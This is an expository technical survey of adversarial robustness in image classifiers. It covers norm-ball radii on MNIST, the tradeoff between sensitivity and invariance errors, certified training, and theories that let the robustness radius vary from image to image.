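# Label-changing images inside standard norm balls, and the tradeoff between sensitivity and invariance in image classifiers

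## Norm balls, human labels and two kinds of classifier error

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker can make such a network switch to a wrong class by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The usual remedy is to train the network to keep its prediction whenever the picture changes by less than a set amount or, better, to prove that it does. All the pictures within that amount of a given picture form a norm ball with radius ε.

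The remedy assumes that every picture in the ball belongs to the same class as the one at its centre. This assumption fails at commonly used radii on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was for years the standard test for this kind of work. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a 3 that turns into a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. People read the changed image as a 5, but a classifier made too robust in this way still labels it 3. Training can therefore stop a classifier from reacting to irrelevant changes but also cause it to miss changes that matter.

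### Measuring a change to an image

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. Researchers mostly use one of these distances between them:

- L-infinity distance: the largest change to any single pixel, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
- L0 distance: the number of pixels that differ at all, by however much.
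- L2 distance: the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

Under L-infinity, ε = 0.3 lets all 784 pixels change by up to 0.3 at once. A black background pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white stroke pixel can fall to 0.7, so the contrast between stroke and background can shrink from 1 to 0.4. At ε = 0.4 it can shrink to 0.2. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which erases the digit. They were discussing an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which no classifier could reach against a competent attacker.

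An L0 radius of 25, by contrast, allows up to 25 of the image's 784 pixels, about 3%, to take any value. That is enough to draw or erase a stroke two pixels wide and twelve long, which is often the only difference between one digit and another.

Which of two image changes is larger can depend on the distance used, so a radius is meaningful only when its distance is stated. The 3 that becomes a 5 has an L0 distance of 20 and an L2 distance of at most √20, or about 4.5. Its L-infinity distance is 1 if any pixel goes from fully black to fully white, so the same altered image can be inside the L0 ball of radius 25 and outside every L-infinity ball in common use. A change of 0.3 to every pixel has an L-infinity distance of only 0.3, but its L0 distance is 784 and its L2 distance is 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, the limit that *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) gives for the L-infinity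 ball of radius 0.3. That L2 distance is nearly twice the maximum for the redrawn 3, though the change is spread over the whole picture.

A model that is robust under one distance may not be robust under another. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity changes. The model kept 88% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could instead change 12 pixels freely.

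### Where the standard radii came from

Most later work uses the same L-infinity radii as Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested at 0.3 on MNIST and at 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 radius is 8/255, or about 0.03, a tenth of the MNIST radius. They said they wanted a set of changes that captures perceptual similarity. They took the L-infinity ball as a natural candidate and left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

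The CIFAR-10 radius has stayed in use, and *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) still calls 8/255 "a common choice". On MNIST, the radius increased as methods improved. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained models at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested them at radii up to 0.45, where a black and a white pixel can come within 0.1 of each other. There is less agreement on L0 radii. Schott and colleagues used 12 pixels, while Tramèr and colleagues used 25. Tramèr and colleagues give no reason for choosing 25, which is also the median number of pixels changed in the label-changing digits that their L0 method produced.

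These choices affect which model looks best. Schott and colleagues found that the Mądry model beat one of their own designs at a radius of 0.3, 88% to 77%, but that a radius of 0.35 would have strongly favoured theirs. They attributed this to the Mądry model having been optimised for exactly 0.3. It seems fair to treat the standard radii as benchmark conventions that may or may not mark the point where people begin to see a different digit.

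### Training for robustness, and proving it

The quantity that all this work tries to lower is the robust error. For a classifier f, and for images x with labels y drawn from the dataset, it is

L_ε(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ].

Here Δ is the change, ‖Δ‖ is its size under the chosen distance, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. An image counts as an error if at least one change inside the ball makes the classifier predict a label other than y. Robust accuracy is one minus this error rate, or the share of images for which no such change exists.

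Adversarial training attacks the problem head-on. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest in which the training procedure picks the model's parameters θ to minimise the loss L (a smooth measure of how wrong the model is), while an attacker picks the change that maximises it:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ].

Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. If a step would take the image outside the ball, PGD moves it to the nearest point inside. The model then trains on the altered images with their original labels. Against the strongest attacks in the 2017 tests, the resulting MNIST model had 89.3% robust accuracy at radius 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 model had 45.8% at radius 8/255.

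Figures like these are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed where the ones tried failed. Gowal and colleagues give an example at the modest radius of 0.1. A small network still classified an 8 correctly after 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found a change inside the same ball that made the network classify the image as a 2.

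Certification closes that gap by calculating a limit on the worst case. In interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues developed, each pixel starts as an interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, with a centre μ and a half-width r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b turns the centres into Wμ + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. Increasing functions between the layers act on the two ends of each interval. The final layer gives a lower and an upper bound on the score of each class. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class, no image in the ball can change the prediction. The method never certifies an unsafe image, but it may fail to certify a safe one because the intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

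Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) combined these intervals with a tighter kind of bound in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They reduced the verified error on MNIST, the share of test images that the proof does not cover, to 7.02% at ε = 0.3 and 12.06% at ε = 0.4. For about 88% of test digits, their model provably gives the original label everywhere in the ball at ε = 0.4, which includes images with only a fifth of the normal contrast.

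The proof is only about the model. In both formulas above, y is the label of the unaltered image, and it stays the same however Δ changes the image.

### The oracle and the two errors

Checking whether y is still the right label for an altered image requires a source of true labels, which Tramèr and colleagues call the oracle, O. It maps every possible image to one of the classes or to an extra answer, ⊥, for images that are "un-labelable", such as a uniformly grey square. In practice, the oracle is a group of people.

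An ideal classifier would match the oracle on every image that has a label, including strange images that no dataset contains. Under the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any image x′ that someone has built so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). This definition is hard to use because a person would have to check each candidate, so researchers turned to a substitute that needs no human checking. Tramèr and colleagues define both this substitute and its counterpart using an image x that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = O(x) = y, and an altered image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

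- x′ is a sensitivity error if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is an invariance error if f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥.

The definition of a sensitivity error does not use the oracle's label for x′. It assumes that changes within ε leave the true label unchanged. When that assumption is false, a model that correctly labels the redrawn 3 as a 5 is counted as making a sensitivity error, which lowers its robust accuracy, while a model that labels it a 3 is counted as correct.

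How far the assumption holds around a particular image depends on the class-change distance,

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ { y, ⊥ } },

the size of the smallest change that moves x into another class. For the running example, ε*(x) under L0 is at most 20. It could be less, because somebody might find a more economical way to turn that 3 into a 5, or into an 8. Examples can only ever push the number down. To establish a floor, people would have to rule out every closer image. The value varies from image to image and depends on the choice of distance, and since the formula skips unlabelable images, a digit may become illegible well before it becomes a different digit.

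If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball around x contains no label-changing image, so invariance errors can occur only outside it. If ε is larger, the ball contains such an image, and a model that keeps the same prediction throughout the ball must misclassify that image. Tramèr and colleagues argue that, for distances like these, no fixed radius can prevent both kinds of error.

Several claims here are easy to confuse but need different evidence. We can establish that a norm ball contains a label-changing image by comparing pixels and asking people to label the images, without using a model. To find out whether a particular robust model mislabels that image, we have to test the model, unless a certificate already determines its prediction. Neither finding shows that no model could do better, since people already read the 3 as a 3 and the 5 as a 5.

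### How the idea developed

The distinction between the two errors goes back to *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. They argued that deep networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too invariant to a wide range of relevant ones. They counted an altered image as an invariance error, however large the alteration, if its true label had changed but an intermediate layer of the network produced the same output as for the original.

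In March 2019, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues connected this to robustness training in a shorter paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, which contrasted "perturbation-based" with "invariance-based" adversarial examples. They presented it at ICLR's SafeML workshop. Its formal definition of the invariance-based kind still had no bound, although the altered digits in its experiments came from L0 and L-infinity attacks on models robust to such changes. Jacobsen and colleagues also advised researchers to set their radii carefully, and warned that one radius for a whole dataset may be hard to justify because some pairs of digits turn into each other more easily than others. The same five authors, in a different order, published the fuller version at another machine-learning conference, ICML, in 2020. This is the paper by Tramèr and colleagues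 that contains the definitions given above.

Tramèr and colleagues added the bound because they looked only at the model's final prediction. Without a limit on distance, it is trivial to find an invariance error by taking a correctly classified 8 and searching the dataset for a different digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. The two images have different true labels but the same prediction, although nobody has altered either one. An ordinary MNIST network with 99.1% accuracy, such as the baseline that Schott and colleagues used, misclassifies about 90 of the 10,000 test images. An unbounded definition would mostly measure these ordinary classification errors. With the bound, any arbitrariness in the choice of distance measure and radius carries over to the definition.

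The authors concede that MNIST can be a poor dataset for studying adversarial examples. They used it because studying excessive robustness requires very robust models. They wrote in 2020 that MNIST was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness in balls of appreciable size. The certified results of Gowal and colleagues illustrate the difference. Their verified error was 8.05% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 93.87% at 1/255 on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

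Part of that advantage comes from peculiarities of MNIST. Most of its pixels are almost black or white, so a network that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image ignores most small changes. Schott and colleagues built such a network and measured 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3 without adversarial training. Jacobsen and colleagues reasonably concluded from these peculiarities that if norm-ball defences work well on any vision task, it will probably be MNIST. Failures on MNIST are therefore evidence against the approach even in the setting that favours it most, but their frequency there is a poor guide to how often they would occur in photographs.

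## The formal argument that one fixed radius cannot prevent both errors

Small pixel changes can alter an image's true label while larger ones leave it intact, which complicates robust training. For example, suppose a handwritten 1 is a white vertical bar, two pixels wide and 20 long. Moving the bar two pixels to the right turns 40 pixels black and 40 others white, and the result is still a 1. Adding a horizontal bar at the top, two pixels high and eight long, changes 16 pixels and produces a 7. The 7 is closer to the original than the shifted 1 is, both in L0 distance (16 against 80) and in L2 distance (4 against about 8.9). Their L-infinity distances are equal because both changes turn at least one pixel from fully black to fully white.

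The argument of Tramèr and colleagues begins with this mismatch, which they call distance-oracle misalignment.

### When a distance is aligned with the oracle

A distance is aligned with the oracle O if, for every image x with label y,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y.

A distance is aligned only if every image is strictly nearer to all members of its own class than to any image outside it. A single exception makes the distance misaligned, and the shifted 1 is an exception for all three distances. Under L-infinity, it is an exception because of a tie.

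No pixel norm could meet this condition on handwritten digits. In the example where changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, suppose the pixels change one at a time. At some step the image stops being a 3. The last 3 in the sequence is one pixel away from an image outside its class, so alignment under L0 would require every other possible 3 to be less than one pixel away from it. The same reasoning rules out L2 and L-infinity if the pixels change by tiny amounts of grey. Misalignment is therefore a very weak assumption, and the argument must depend mostly on its other assumptions.

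The definition treats images that people cannot label as outside the class, while the class-change distance ε*(x) ignores them. A digit close to an illegible smudge is therefore enough to show misalignment, but the argument requires a nearby image that people assign to another class, such as the 7.

### The argument for a single image

The argument concerns one image x with label y, and has these premises:

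1. Some image x₂ belongs to another class and is exactly ε*(x) away from x. No image of another class is closer.
2. Some image x₁ has the same label as x but is more than ε*(x) away. Misalignment supplies this premise.
3. Training has succeeded at x, so the model predicts y everywhere in the ball of radius ε around x.

If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, and premises 1 and 3 imply an invariance error there, however the model was built or trained. The argument for this case does not need premise 2. Tramèr and colleagues group the borderline value ε = ε*(x) with the smaller radii, but their balls include the boundary, so x₂ is already inside at that value.

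If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂, so robustness at x does not constrain the prediction for x₁. Tramèr and colleagues write that the model "might misclassify" x₁, and so react to a change that does not matter. But it may classify x₁ correctly, either because it has learned that position is irrelevant to whether a digit is a 1 or because x₁ lies in the ball around another training image. A mistake on x₁ would also lie outside the radius used in training, so it would count as a sensitivity error only under a larger radius. This half of the argument shows that robustness at x does not rule out an error, but it does not prove that one exists.

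The 7 (x₂) is closer to x than the shifted 1 (x₁) is, so any ball around x that includes x₁ also includes x₂. No radius can therefore guarantee the right answer on the shifted 1 without also requiring the wrong answer on the 7. This conflict arises for a single image, so choosing a separate radius for each image would not remove it, although doing so could avoid radii that are plainly too large for some digits.

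### Why the result is not an impossibility theorem

A model that matched the oracle on every labelable image would label both the shifted 1 and the 7 correctly. It would make no invariance errors and would change its prediction only when the true label changed. The argument does not rule out such a model, which would violate premise 3 whenever ε reached ε*(x). The result limits what can be achieved by training a model to keep its prediction constant within a fixed distance.

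Other researchers had already separated that objective from agreement with the true labels. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compared two kinds of risk, which in the present notation are

- constant-in-the-ball risk: the probability that some z in the ball around x has f(z) ≠ O(x);
- exact-in-the-ball risk: the probability that some z in the ball around x has f(z) ≠ O(z).

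Constant-in-the-ball risk is the robust error that adversarial training tries to reduce. The true labelling always has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero, but its constant-in-the-ball risk can be as high as 100%. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the input is a string of bits and the label is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any bit changes the correct label, so a classifier that labels every string correctly has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%, even at a radius of one bit.

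*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) prefers the exact version, although it requires true labels for the altered inputs. The paper shows that reusing the original label is harmless when the model classifies the original input x correctly and all inputs close to x share its true label, a condition it calls "truth proximity".

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) goes further. Accuracy and robustness conflict when label-changing perturbations count as attacks, and the paper calls this conflict an "illusion". This seems right as a point about definitions, since the conflict disappears once a changed prediction counts as an error only when the true label has stayed the same. But a network already trained to keep its prediction constant inside the ball still makes its mistakes, whichever definition we use.

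### A lower bound on the sum of the two errors

The definitions also yield a bound that applies to every classifier, including one that training has made only partly robust. Let L_ε(f) be the robust error, and let I_ε(f) be the rate of invariance errors: the share of images that f labels correctly and that have at least one invariance error within distance ε. Then

L_ε(f) + I_ε(f) ≥ P[ ε*(x) ≤ ε ].

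The right-hand side is the share of dataset images whose ball contains a label-changing image. To prove the bound, take any such image x with label y, and let x′ be a label-changing image in its ball. There are two cases.

- Somewhere in the ball, f predicts a label other than y. Then x counts towards the robust error. This includes the case in which f misclassifies x itself.
- Everywhere in the ball, f predicts y. Then f is right about x and also predicts y for x′, where the true label is something else. So x counts towards the invariance errors.

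Every image with ε*(x) ≤ ε therefore contributes to at least one of the two terms, and averaging over the dataset gives the result. The proof assumes that the dataset's labels agree with the oracle, but it does not use misalignment and works for any distance.

In terms of robust accuracy, the bound is

I_ε(f) ≥ robust accuracy − P[ ε*(x) > ε ].

Suppose a model has 90% robust accuracy at some radius, but only 60% of the images keep their true label throughout the ball. The model must then make invariance errors around at least 30% of the images. For a certified model, the robust accuracy comes with a proof, so we only need to measure how many images have label-changing neighbours.

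The bound doesn't reflect how rare or hard to find invariance errors are within a ball, because an image counts if its ball contains even one. It also implies nothing about invariance errors if the robust error is larger than the share on the right-hand side.

### A one-pixel example

In a simple example, each image is a single pixel with a whole-number brightness from 0 to 10. People call levels 0 to 4 "dark" and levels 5 to 10 "bright". The dataset contains four equally common images, at levels 1, 3, 8 and 9. Their class-change distances are 4, 2, 4 and 5. Distance is misaligned with the labels even here, because level 3 is nearer to the bright level 5 than to the dark level 0.

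The table compares three classifiers. One reproduces the true labelling, one has its cutoff one level too high (so it labels level 5 as dark), and one always predicts "bright". Each entry gives the robust error plus the rate of invariance errors.

| Radius ε | Share with ε*(x) ≤ ε | True labelling | Cutoff one level too high | Always "bright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% + 0% = 0% | 0% + 0% = 0% | 50% + 0% = 50% |
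| 2 | 25% | 25% + 0% = 25% | 0% + 25% = 25% | 50% + 0% = 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% + 0% = 75% | 75% + 50% = 125% | 50% + 25% = 75% |

At radius 1, the true labelling and the classifier that mislabels level 5 both have zero robust error. So would a classifier that labelled everything up to level 6 as dark, although it would be wrong about level 6, which is only two steps from the bright image at level 8. Training at radius 1 therefore allows these mistakes but does not require them.

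At radius 2, the ball around the image at level 3 includes a bright image, level 5. To have zero robust error, a classifier must label levels 0 to 5 as dark and levels 6 to 10 as bright, which is wrong for level 5. The true labelling does worse on the training objective, with a robust error of 25%, because it correctly gives levels 3 and 5 different labels. More data of the same kind or a better optimiser would not help, since the mistaken classifier is the one that minimises the objective.

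At radius 4, a classifier that always predicts "bright" has a robust error of 50%, the lowest any classifier can achieve, while the true labelling has 75%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes this effect more generally. When the ball grows to cover the whole input space, a constant function has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, but the true labelling still has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk. Jacobsen and colleagues also used a constant classifier as their extreme case. Because no change to an image can alter its prediction, it is perfectly stable but misses every change of class.

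### Gaps between the classes in real datasets

The mistaken classifier's error at radius 2 goes undetected because the dataset has no images between levels 3 and 8. Real datasets have similar gaps. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance is nearly seven times the usual radius of 8/255.

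They then proved that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, an altered image is at most 0.3 from the training digit it came from. By the triangle inequality, it is at least 0.737 − 0.3 = 0.437 from every training digit of another class. The prediction therefore cannot change, so the classifier has 100% robust accuracy on the training images.

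The classifier may still be wrong about some images in those balls. Its robust error is zero, so by the lower bound its rate of invariance errors is at least the share of training images with ε*(x) ≤ 0.3. The figure of 0.737 describes distances between images in the dataset, whereas ε*(x) depends on every image that people could label, including ones nobody has drawn. A wide gap between the classes in a dataset is therefore compatible with a short class-change distance, and it lets a classifier be wrong about the images in between without losing any test accuracy. Yang and colleagues were answering a different question, with a smaller MNIST radius of 0.1, and their theorem is sound for the labels it uses.

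### A different tradeoff, between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a conflict between standard accuracy, on unaltered images, and robust accuracy. Both are scored against the original label, whatever people would call the altered image. In the paper's constructed dataset, one feature matches the label with probability p and many others are each only weakly related to it. Combining the weak features gives nearly perfect standard accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them with a small change. The paper proves that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, 99% standard accuracy allows no more than 19% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes are far enough apart to avoid this conflict in principle, and blamed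 current training methods for the accuracy that robust models lose in practice. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) derives an explicit curve for how much ordinary risk a classifier must accept to reduce its adversarial risk. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) uses "sensitivity" in another sense, for the rate at which accuracy changes as the parameters of the data distribution shift. None of these results measures invariance errors, which Jacobsen and colleagues proposed tracking separately from accuracy and sensitivity.

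### Building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues consider replacing pixel distances with a distance that is aligned with the oracle. They prove a lemma that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input. The proof shows how to turn either one into the other.

**From a distance to a classifier.** Suppose that dist is aligned. Choose one example of each class, α₁ to α_C, where C is the number of classes and αᵢ has the true label i. To classify a new image x, find the nearest example and return its label. Let the true label of x be y. The example α_y is in the same class as x, and all the others are outside it, so alignment gives

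dist(x, α_y) < dist(x, αᵢ) for every i ≠ y.

The nearest example is α_y, so the classifier returns y. For MNIST, any ten labelled images would be enough if they included one of each digit. The published proof is longer and uses limits of sequences of images. Its limiting step establishes only "at least as far", not "farther" as stated, but the lemma still holds because the direct comparison above does not need that step.

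**From a classifier to a distance.** Suppose that f agrees with the oracle everywhere. Define

dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise.

Two images of the same class are at distance 0, and two images of different classes are at distance 1. Since 0 < 1, the distance is aligned. (For this to hold with unlabelable images, f must also be able to reject them.)

This second distance is correct but useless for training. A ball with a radius below 1 contains exactly the images in the same class as its centre, so robustness within the ball means classifying the whole class correctly. Anyone who could compute the ball would already have the classifier that training is meant to produce.

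Here, "as hard as" means only that a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other with little extra computation. A fully aligned distance can classify an image with C distance calculations, and a classifier can compare a pair of images in two runs. The lemma does not show that either problem is computationally intractable or unsolvable, and human labellers are a working example of the oracle. Its practical implication is that nobody should expect to write down a fully aligned distance before training a classifier with it.

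The lemma also requires alignment to be global, which is an extremely strong condition. Every 3, however slanted, thick or off-centre, must be closer to every other 3 than to any image of anything else. Research on clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups, uses the same condition. Ben-David and Reyzin (2011), in *Data Stability in Clustering*, call it strict separation and describe it as "quite strong", because any choice of one centre per group then recovers all the groups. The nearest-example classifier uses the same mechanism, which they described nine years before the lemma was published. They showed that strict separation follows when every point is more than 2 + √3 (about 3.7) times closer to the centre of its own group than to any other centre, and that a ratio of exactly 2 + √3 is not enough. According to Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical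 Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, different researchers have independently defined groups of this kind and named them "strong", "nice" or "valid" clusters.

*Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) defines two weaker versions of strict separation. In the first, strict separation holds once a small fraction of the points is removed. In the second, each point may have a limited number of near neighbours from the wrong group. The lemma partly carries over to the first version. If the examples come from the remaining points, the nearest-example rule classifies all of those points correctly and can fail only on the removed ones. A nearly aligned distance would therefore give a nearly perfect classifier, which suggests that such a distance would also be hard to find.

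However, robust training requires much less than alignment. A ball around a training image is safe if it excludes images of other classes, even if it does not contain every image of the same class. The lemma therefore does not rule out distances that are better than L0, L2 or L-infinity at separating changes that matter from changes that do not. A model trained with such a distance could avoid mistakes inside its balls, though it could still make them outside.

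## Theories that let the radius vary from image to image

Some images are close to another class and others are far from every other class, so a radius that suits one image can be too large or too small for another. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently proposed letting the radius depend on the image. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) had already trained networks with a separate radius for each image, but the two 2021 papers offer a theory of how large each radius should be. Both attribute the conflict between robustness and accuracy to using one radius for a whole dataset. The title of Chowdhury and Urner's conference version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), states their conclusion.

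Both theories start from a Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate on the data distribution. For each image that can occur, it picks the most probable label.

### Three images at unequal distances from the boundary

Suppose again that each image is a single pixel, now with any brightness from 0 to 20. People call it dark below 10 and bright from 10 upwards, and every brightness occurs in the data. Images A, B and C have brightness 9, 12 and 18, so they are 1, 2 and 8 away from the class boundary. (Balls in this section exclude their edges.)

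| Image | True label | Distance to boundary | Ball at fixed radius 2 | Ball at variable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9) | dark | 1 | 7 to 11, partly bright | 8 to 10, all dark |
| B (12) | bright | 2 | 10 to 14, all bright | 10 to 14, all bright |
| C (18) | bright | 8 | 16 to 20, all bright | 10 to 20, all bright |

A fixed radius of 2 fails on A because A's ball overlaps B's between 10 and 11, and no classifier can label an image both dark and bright. A fixed radius of 1 removes the overlap but protects C only against changes smaller than 1, although C stays bright under changes up to 8. If each image's radius equals its distance to the boundary, the true label is constant within each of the three balls.

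Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri make the same point with a picture of red and blue regions in a plane. Large balls around two nearby points of opposite colours overlap, which reduces accuracy. Shrinking every ball until those two no longer overlap reduces robustness at a third point, which is far from the other colour and could have had a much larger ball.

### The adaptive robust loss

Bayes optimal classifiers can differ on images that never occur, because the labels of those images do not affect the error rate. Chowdhury and Urner therefore choose one, the margin-canonical Bayes predictor, here called g. It gives such an image the label of the class whose region of data is closer.

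Let B_g(x) be the largest ball around x on which g is constant, and B_f(x) the same for the model f. The adaptive robust loss is

ℓ_ar(f, x, y) = 1{ f(x) ≠ y, or B_g(x) is not contained in B_f(x) }.

The model must label x correctly and keep that label at least as far from x as g does. Since g always meets the second requirement, its adaptive robust loss equals its ordinary error. The most accurate classifier is therefore never penalised for changing its prediction where the class changes in the data.

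Chowdhury and Urner also show when a fixed radius r is harmless. Let Φ(r) be the share of the data that lies within r of an image to which g gives a different label. If Φ(r) is at most τ, any classifier with the lowest possible robust error at r has an ordinary error within τ of the minimum. But suppose the data consist of two equally common images with different labels. If r is even slightly larger than the distance between them, a constant prediction has the lowest robust error but is wrong on half the data.

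In practice nobody knows g, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from a labelled dataset. They measure the distance ρ(x) from each image x to the nearest image with a different label, and use a ball of radius cρ(x) around x. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels cannot overlap. They then draw new training points from each ball and give them the label of the image at its centre.

Chowdhury and Urner's learning theorem concerns one-nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training point. If the true labels involve no randomness and c is 1/2, the classifier's ordinary error falls below any chosen level once the dataset is large enough, even with the extra points. The theorem does not bound the adaptive robust loss, and they only conjecture that the accuracy result holds for other learning methods. The sample size in the theorem grows like (3√d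 / r)^d, where d is the number of pixels. For MNIST, √d is 28 and no L2 distance exceeds 28, so the bound is above 3^784, or about 10^374 images. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not prove it.

They also trained small neural networks on five synthetic two-dimensional datasets. Variable radii gave the lowest adaptive robust loss on four of them. On a dataset of sine curves, ordinary error was 3.8% with variable radii, 7.1% with the best fixed radius and 10.4% without extra points. These networks used c = 2/3, which is outside the range the theorem covers. They tested robustness on points drawn within half the distance from a data point to the nearest one with a different label, and assumed that the label stayed the same there.

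### The neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri arrive at essentially the same reference classifier, which they call the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier. It follows the Bayes optimal label on the data and copies the label of the nearest image in the data everywhere else. They differ from Chowdhury and Urner in the region where they demand robustness. Around an image x it is

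V_x = { x′ : dist(x, x′) < dist(x′, the other class) },

where "the other class" means the images in the data distribution that have the opposite label or are equally likely to have either. V_x always contains the ball whose radius is half the distance from x to the other class. It can extend much further in directions that lead away from that class.

This shape can help with the shifted 1 from the previous section, whereas a variable radius alone cannot, because the 7 is closer to the original 1 than the shifted 1 is. If the 7's bar extends to the left and the 1 moves to the right, the shifted 1 differs from the 7 in 96 pixels and from the original 1 in only 80, so it belongs to V_x as long as the data contain no other 7. If the data also contain a 7 in the shifted position, 16 pixels away from the shifted 1, the shifted 1 is no longer in V_x. The reference classifier then labels it a 7,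 unless the data contain another 1 that is closer to it than the shifted 7 is.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their classifier is correct throughout V_x for as large a share of the data as any classifier, robust or not, can label correctly. Requiring robustness on these regions therefore does not reduce accuracy. They also state that no equally accurate classifier can be constant on strictly larger regions around every image. The pixel example is an exception. When every brightness occurs, V_x around A stops at 9.5, halfway to the nearest bright image, but the true label stays dark up to 10. The true label also stays constant beyond V_x around every other image.

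Their consistency results go further than Chowdhury and Urner's theorem because they cover robustness as well as accuracy. The definition shrinks V_x by requiring x′ to be closer to x than κ times its distance to the other class, with κ below 1. A learning method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every such κ, the share of images whose whole shrunken region it labels correctly approaches the best possible accuracy as the dataset grows. A method that takes a vote among the k nearest training points is neighbourhood consistent exactly when k grows faster than the logarithm of the dataset's size but more slowly than the size itself. For ordinary accuracy, k can grow more slowly than the logarithm as long as it grows without limit, because the vote doesn't have to be correct throughout a region.

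Kernel classifiers, which weight training points by distance, also qualify if the weights fall off quickly enough. On synthetic circles with 20% of the labels flipped, an exponential kernel approached 80% on both accuracy and robustness, the best possible result. A polynomial kernel became accurate but not robust. Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, can fail because a cell that never contains data never gets a meaningful label, even if it is clearly closer to one class. The theorems cover two-class problems and do not extend to neural networks.

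### Images that people can label but the data never contain

In the pixel example, the variable radii matched the true boundary because every brightness occurred in the data. Suppose people label images as before, but the data contain only A, B and C. The reference classifier now puts its boundary halfway between A and B, at 10.5, so A's radius becomes 1.5, although its class-change distance ε*(x) is still 1. Without B, the boundary moves to 13.5 and A's radius rises to 4.5. A model with zero adaptive robust loss must then call everything from 10 to 13.5 dark, while people call it bright.

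The same can happen with any dataset. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the nearest differently labelled image in the data. People label that image differently from x, so ε*(x) is at most D(x) and can be far smaller. The radius on which the reference classifier is constant lies between D(x)/2 and D(x), and neither theory guarantees that it is below ε*(x). If this radius is larger than ε*(x), a model that is robust at x must make an invariance error. The lower bound from the previous section still holds when each image x has its own radius r(x). The robust error and the rate of invariance errors add up to at least the share of images with ε*(x) < r(x).

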